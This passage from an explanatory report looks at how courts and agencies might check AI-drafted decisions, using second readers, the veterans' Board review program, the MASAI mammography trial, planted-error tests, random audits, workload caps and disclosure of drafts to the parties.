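The tool could help catch omissions because it starts from a list of what the law requires and can report that a document is missing. Drafting software has no such list unless someone supplies one. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a similar tool could help with eviction defaults, where staff have to compare leases and rent records. If its list included a check for any explanation of why the tenant missed the hearing, the tool could direct the judge to the hospital letter. It would still miss important facts that nobody had thought to list.

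## Can second readers, audits and workload limits catch what one reviewer misses?

Software can check a draft against a list, but it usually takes a person to notice a problem that isn't on the list. A court could therefore have more people check each draft, or give each person more time. But extra checking does not always help. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, a team of lawyers reviewed judges' drafts for nearly 15 years without any measurable benefit to veterans.

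### A review team that made no difference

The Board hears appeals from veterans whom the government has refused disability payments or other benefits. About 90 judges used to decide some 50,000 cases a year, which gave them roughly 3.6 hours per case. Full-time staff attorneys examined a random sample of 5% to 10% of the judges' draft decisions before release. An attorney who found a legal error sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft.

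The reviewed drafts were chosen at random, so on average they were like the rest. If the review removed errors, veterans should have appealed a smaller share of the reviewed decisions, and the appeal court should have sent a smaller share back. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable difference in either rate. Their estimates were precise, so they are unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

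The attorneys were among the Board's best, and one of the researchers, David Ames, used to run their office. He had come to suspect that "our work was not benefiting veterans", according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

Ho and colleagues blame the program's design. The Board used the same reviews to correct errors and to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, and every error the attorneys recorded lowered that rate. The Board counted errors very leniently and reported accuracy of 91% to 95%, which means the attorneys found fault with at most 9 drafts in 100. The judges had nothing to correct in the others. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had cleared, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

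That last figure is weaker evidence of inaccuracy than it looks, because veterans tend to appeal the decisions with the clearest flaws. If only one decision in 20 went to court, three-quarters of those would be less than 4% of all decisions, which is compatible with 94% accuracy. The randomized comparison avoids this problem, so it is better evidence. But any draft might have been selected, so the comparison can't show whether the prospect of review made judges more careful with every draft.

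The Board has kept the program. In *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the attorneys reported only errors the Board considered "undebatable". The team told a judge about an error only if its chief and most of its members agreed, and the judge could then ignore it. Over three years, the court sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. Board officials later told GAO that judges must now state in writing whether they accept the feedback.

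### A second reader for every draft

The Board's attorneys checked only a sample. A court could instead have a second person read every draft, but that person, like a second AI, would help less if they missed the same errors as the first reader.

If two readers each catch 60% of 1,000 faulty drafts and their misses are unrelated, they will together miss 160. But some errors may be harder to notice than others. If 300 of the drafts had an omission that any reader had only a 10% chance of noticing, and the other 700 had errors that each reader caught about 81% of the time, each reader would still catch 60% overall. Together, though, the two would miss 267 faulty drafts, 243 of them with omissions.

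Readers may also relax because they know someone else will check.

| Who reads the drafts | Faulty drafts that escape, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One reader | 400 |
| Two readers, unrelated misses | 160 |
| Two readers who find the same errors hard | 267 |
| The same two, each catching a third fewer errors because of the other | 408 |

In the last row, two readers do slightly worse than one careful reader and cost twice as much. The numbers are invented, but the behavior has real examples. Adding a second crew member did not help in Skitka's flight simulator, and in the Alabama prison case one lawyer skipped a detailed review because he assumed a colleague had done it. A court can reduce this risk by having the second reader work from the case file before seeing the first reader's comments.

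The second reader also has to be free to disagree. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US government advisory body, warns that reviewers who work under the people they review may hold back for fear of their jobs. Judge Wingate's second law clerk is in this position. Colleagues of equal rank are freer to object, but they can settle on the same misreading of the law and approve each other's mistakes. Still, the report describes a field study in which health inspectors who visited premises together and reviewed each other's work became more accurate and consistent.

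The staffing needed for second checks is manageable if each check is short. Giving every immigration case a second check of 11.5 minutes would take about 187,000 hours a year, the work of some 93 full-time readers for 753 judges. Keeping those readers may be harder than hiring them. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that one US immigration appeals office cut back supervisors' review of some officers' drafts as caseloads rose.

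### What mammography found

In breast cancer screening, a second reader may not be necessary for every case. In the control group of the Swedish MASAI trial, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

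*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to the two groups. The main measure was interval cancers, the closest equivalent in screening to errors that escape review. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

| | Two radiologists | AI-directed reading |
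|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the new arrangement was no more than 20% worse, and they did, with a plausible range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The improvement in the share of cancers caught is less likely to be due to chance. The new arrangement also cut scan-reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

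A court could copy this by having one person read every draft and a second person read only the drafts that software rates as risky or in which a mistake would do serious harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends the closest human control for high-value decisions and those affecting vulnerable people.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from directing the second reading and how much from having software point out suspicious areas. Its software assessed images that no AI had made, whereas software that rates AI drafts for a court may share the drafting tool's weaknesses. The researchers also eventually learned about missed cancers because the women became ill, while many errors in court orders are never discovered.

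### Planting errors on purpose

Airports measure how often screeners miss threats by using software that occasionally inserts a false image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether they caught the test, and supervisors can see what share of the tests each screener catches. The tests also make threats seem more common, which should counter the low-prevalence effect.

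A court could do the same by changing a date in a draft, misdescribing a holding or deleting the paragraph about the tenant's hospital letter. This would measure the catch rate directly. It would also allow an estimate of how many real errors escape. If reviewers catch a share s of the planted errors and find F real ones, the number of real errors they miss is about

F × (1 − s) / s

A reviewer who catches 60% of the planted errors and finds 30 real ones has probably missed about 20.

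The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Lijo warns that artificial errors can be easier to find than natural ones. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment caught 89% of the planted figures that belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of planted error. A court would need to base its planted errors on mistakes its drafting tool has made, including omissions. It would also need to vary them, because planted targets in search experiments mainly helped people find more targets of the same kind.

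One judge would see too few planted errors in a year to give a reliable catch rate. If one draft in 50 contained a planted error, an immigration judge would see about 26 a year, and a measured catch rate of 60% would be uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way. Pooling results from 30 judges would reduce that uncertainty to roughly 3 or 4 points, or somewhat more if the judges differ greatly. It would also avoid the need to grade individual judges, since grading them could threaten their independence.

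Planting errors in drafts adds little to a judge's workload, because the judge has to review the drafts anyway. The main danger is that a planted error ends up in an issued order. Judges Neals and Wingate both said that their courts had issued early drafts by mistake, so a court would need software that removes every planted error before an order can go out. The court should also tell judges in advance that it runs such tests.

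### Auditing a random sample

A court can plant errors to measure how well reviewers check, but it has to thoroughly examine a random sample of decisions to find out how many real errors remain.

If a share q of drafts is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen drafts are all sound is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% and solving for n gives approximately

n = 3/q

An auditor who checks 300 drafts and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all drafts are faulty. The same confidence requires 60 error-free drafts for a 5% limit and 3,000 for a 0.1% limit. If the auditor finds one error, the 1% limit requires about 475 drafts instead of 300.

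Even a good tool can easily fail this test.

| True error rate | Chance that 300 drafts are all sound |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

A tool with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail nearly four times out of five. A court that wants a reasonable chance of passing therefore needs either a tool with an error rate far below the limit or a much larger sample that allows a few errors.

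One auditor would need seven and a half weeks to check 300 drafts at an hour each. Auditors also miss errors. If they catch 80% of them, finding none in 300 drafts shows only that the error rate is below 1.25%.

Auditing AI drafts before the judge sees them shows how often the tool is wrong, and auditing signed orders shows how often errors get past review. A court that did both could calculate what share of errors its reviewers catch. If 6% of the drafts and 2% of the signed orders were faulty, reviewers would be removing about two-thirds of the errors, assuming they added none of their own.

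An audit between signing and release can also correct the decisions it examines while the judge still remembers the case, but it delays those decisions. Ho, Marcus and Ray explain that the Social Security Administration combines the approaches. In one program, its staff sample cases before a decision is final. In another, they review decisions that judges have already issued, with 60 days to correct them before payments begin.

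Appeals can't replace a random sample. In benefits cases, usually only people who have lost can appeal, and those without lawyers or money often don't. An agency that relied only on appeals would learn little about wrongful grants or its most vulnerable claimants.

The Home Office screened every summary in its pilot, but auditing only a sample of decisions leaves most people unprotected. If auditors corrected every error in 5% of decisions, 95% of the errors would still go out. Sampling helps mainly through what the court does with the results. Social Security's appeals staff sorted errors into 156 types and mapped where each occurred. Some errors persisted because the agency's policy was unclear, so the agency rewrote it. One rewritten rule can prevent the same mistake in thousands of cases, including those no auditor reviews.

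A statistically sound audit can still mislead. At the veterans' Board, attorneys sample about 300 drafts a month, enough to estimate the accuracy rate to within five percentage points. But if they count only undebatable errors, the rate will leave out debatable ones however large the sample is. GAO also found that the Board had lost data and could not support its published accuracy rates for two of four years. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend publishing anonymized records of each reviewed decision so that outsiders can test an agency's figures.

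### Limiting the workload

Second readers and audits add checks after the adjudicator's own. A court could also try to improve that first check by setting a minimum review time or limiting how many AI-assisted decisions a person may sign each day.

Software could easily enforce a minimum time by disabling the signature button for ten minutes after a judge opens a draft. But the judge might spend those minutes on something else. In the eviction court, ten minutes for each of the 100 cases in a three-hour session would add up to 16 hours and 40 minutes. The court would have to hire more judges, postpone most of the cases or stop using AI drafts for most of them.

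Workload caps have been tried, though not on AI-assisted decisions. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that in 2013 Social Security limited each judge to 960 decisions a year as part of an effort to improve quality, but they give no evidence of whether accuracy improved. The cap was too high to affect most judges. In 2018, about 1,500 judges completed some 750,000 cases, an average of 500 each. A cap that high can stop an unusually fast judge from signing decisions almost unread, but it gives the typical judge no extra time.

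The same cap would affect a large share of immigration judges. If all 753 permanent judges completed exactly 960 cases a year, they would finish about 723,000, roughly 251,000 fewer than in fiscal 2026. Making up the difference would take about 262 more judges.

Adding even a few minutes to each case can create a backlog. If a court receives 10,000 cases a year and has just enough judges to spend 30 minutes on each, a rule that adds five minutes per case would let it finish only 8,571, and the backlog would grow by more than 1,400 a year. An AI tool can prevent this if it saves more time than the rule adds. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that meaningful oversight uses up the time saved, but Nevada's estimates suggest that this is true only of short cases.

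It is also hard to tell from official figures whether extra time improves decisions. The veterans' Board increased its output by 62% in one year, from 52,661 cases in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, and reported 94% accuracy for 2018, well within its usual range. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, another SIEPR article, rejects that accuracy figure. A court that limited workloads would need a better measure of accuracy to know whether the limit was worth the longer queue.

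### Showing the draft to the parties

The tenant in the eviction case knows about the hospital letter without having to read the file. If the court sent both sides the AI draft before the judge signed it and gave them a few days to object, the tenant could point out that the draft left out the letter, and this would take almost none of the judges' time.

Some US veterans' organizations have been able to see draft benefits decisions before the government issued them. In *Rosinski, No. 18-0678* (2019), a lawyer asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims for the same access, and the court granted his request in part. No AI was involved, but an agency could use the same process for AI drafts.

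The parties need to see the draft itself, or at least its account of the facts, because a tenant can't work out which sentence to dispute from a notice that the court uses AI.

Disclosure works worst where people have no lawyers. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, argue that American civil procedure already offers many chances to be heard, but that millions of people can't use them. In most civil cases now, an institution with a lawyer, such as a bank or corporate landlord, faces a person without one.

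Disclosure could therefore make decisions more accurate but less fair. A court's draft eviction rulings might contain 100 errors, 50 that hurt landlords and 50 that hurt tenants. If landlords' lawyers catch 80% of the errors against their clients, and tenants without lawyers catch 20% of the errors against themselves, 10 errors that hurt landlords and 40 that hurt tenants will remain. The court would have half as many errors, but the share that hurt tenants would rise from 50% to 80%.

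Marcus and colleagues want courts to make up for this themselves, with judges explaining the issues and drawing out relevant facts, and court administrators monitoring errors across the whole system. They find support in *Turner v. Rogers*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about a father jailed for not paying child support. The justices held that he had no automatic right to a lawyer, but that the trial court needed other safeguards, such as finding out whether he could afford to pay.

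Similarly, a court could send the tenant a plain question instead of a three-page ruling: "The draft says you gave no reason for missing the hearing. Is that right?" The tenant could answer without any legal knowledge. But someone would still have to decide which facts to ask about, and a tenant who is in hospital might not reply in time. Every extra step also delays the decision and gives the losing side another chance to reargue the case.

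### Should agencies have to prove that checking works?

Each of these arrangements has drawbacks, and an agency can adopt any of them without knowing whether it catches errors. Ben Green (2021) wants to reverse the burden of proof. He argues that people often can't do the checking policies expect of them, and that requiring it lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for flawed tools.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight would work. It would then have to submit that justification for public review and get democratic approval before adopting the tool. Green calls this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight.

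For an AI drafting tool, the court could gather the evidence by testing how many planted errors judges catch under a normal caseload. It might find that they catch 50% with two minutes per draft and 85% with 15. It could then decide whether judges have 15 minutes for each draft and, if not, whether to use the tool. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, similarly treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

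Institutions can avoid responsibility too, however. The veterans' Board seemed to have the safeguards it needed, including random samples, expert reviewers and a published accuracy rate, but for years it used them to make its decisions look better than they were. When an approval passes through a vendor, a committee and a public hearing, it may be harder to say who is to blame for an error than when one judge signs. But a court could adopt Green's proposal and keep the signature, demanding evidence from its administrators while still holding the judge responsible for the order.

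Delay is a more serious objection. When Ho and colleagues published their study, a disputed veterans' claim took an average of seven years to resolve. SIEPR reports an estimate by government inspectors that 7% of the appeals the benefits office counted as resolved in one quarter of 2016 had ended because the veteran died waiting. If an AI tool could shorten such a queue, every month an agency spent proving that its reviewers were careful enough would harm the people still waiting.

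Checking also takes time that judges could spend on other cases. If ten extra minutes per case prevent three wrong decisions in every 100 cases, each wrong decision prevented takes about five and a half hours of a judge's time. At the immigration courts' average pace, a judge could decide three or four other cases in that time. A court might reasonably accept this when someone could be deported to a country where they could face torture, but not when the case concerns a small debt that it can easily refund.

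To gather the evidence Green wants, an agency also has to use the tool on some cases. It could begin with closed cases, as Nevada did, but where Nevada tested only the software, it could also test whether referees catch planted errors within their usual time limits. If that went well, it could use the tool in a randomly chosen share of new cases and have outside auditors examine decisions made with and without it. That would probably take months, but people whose cases were outside the trial would wait no longer than they do now.
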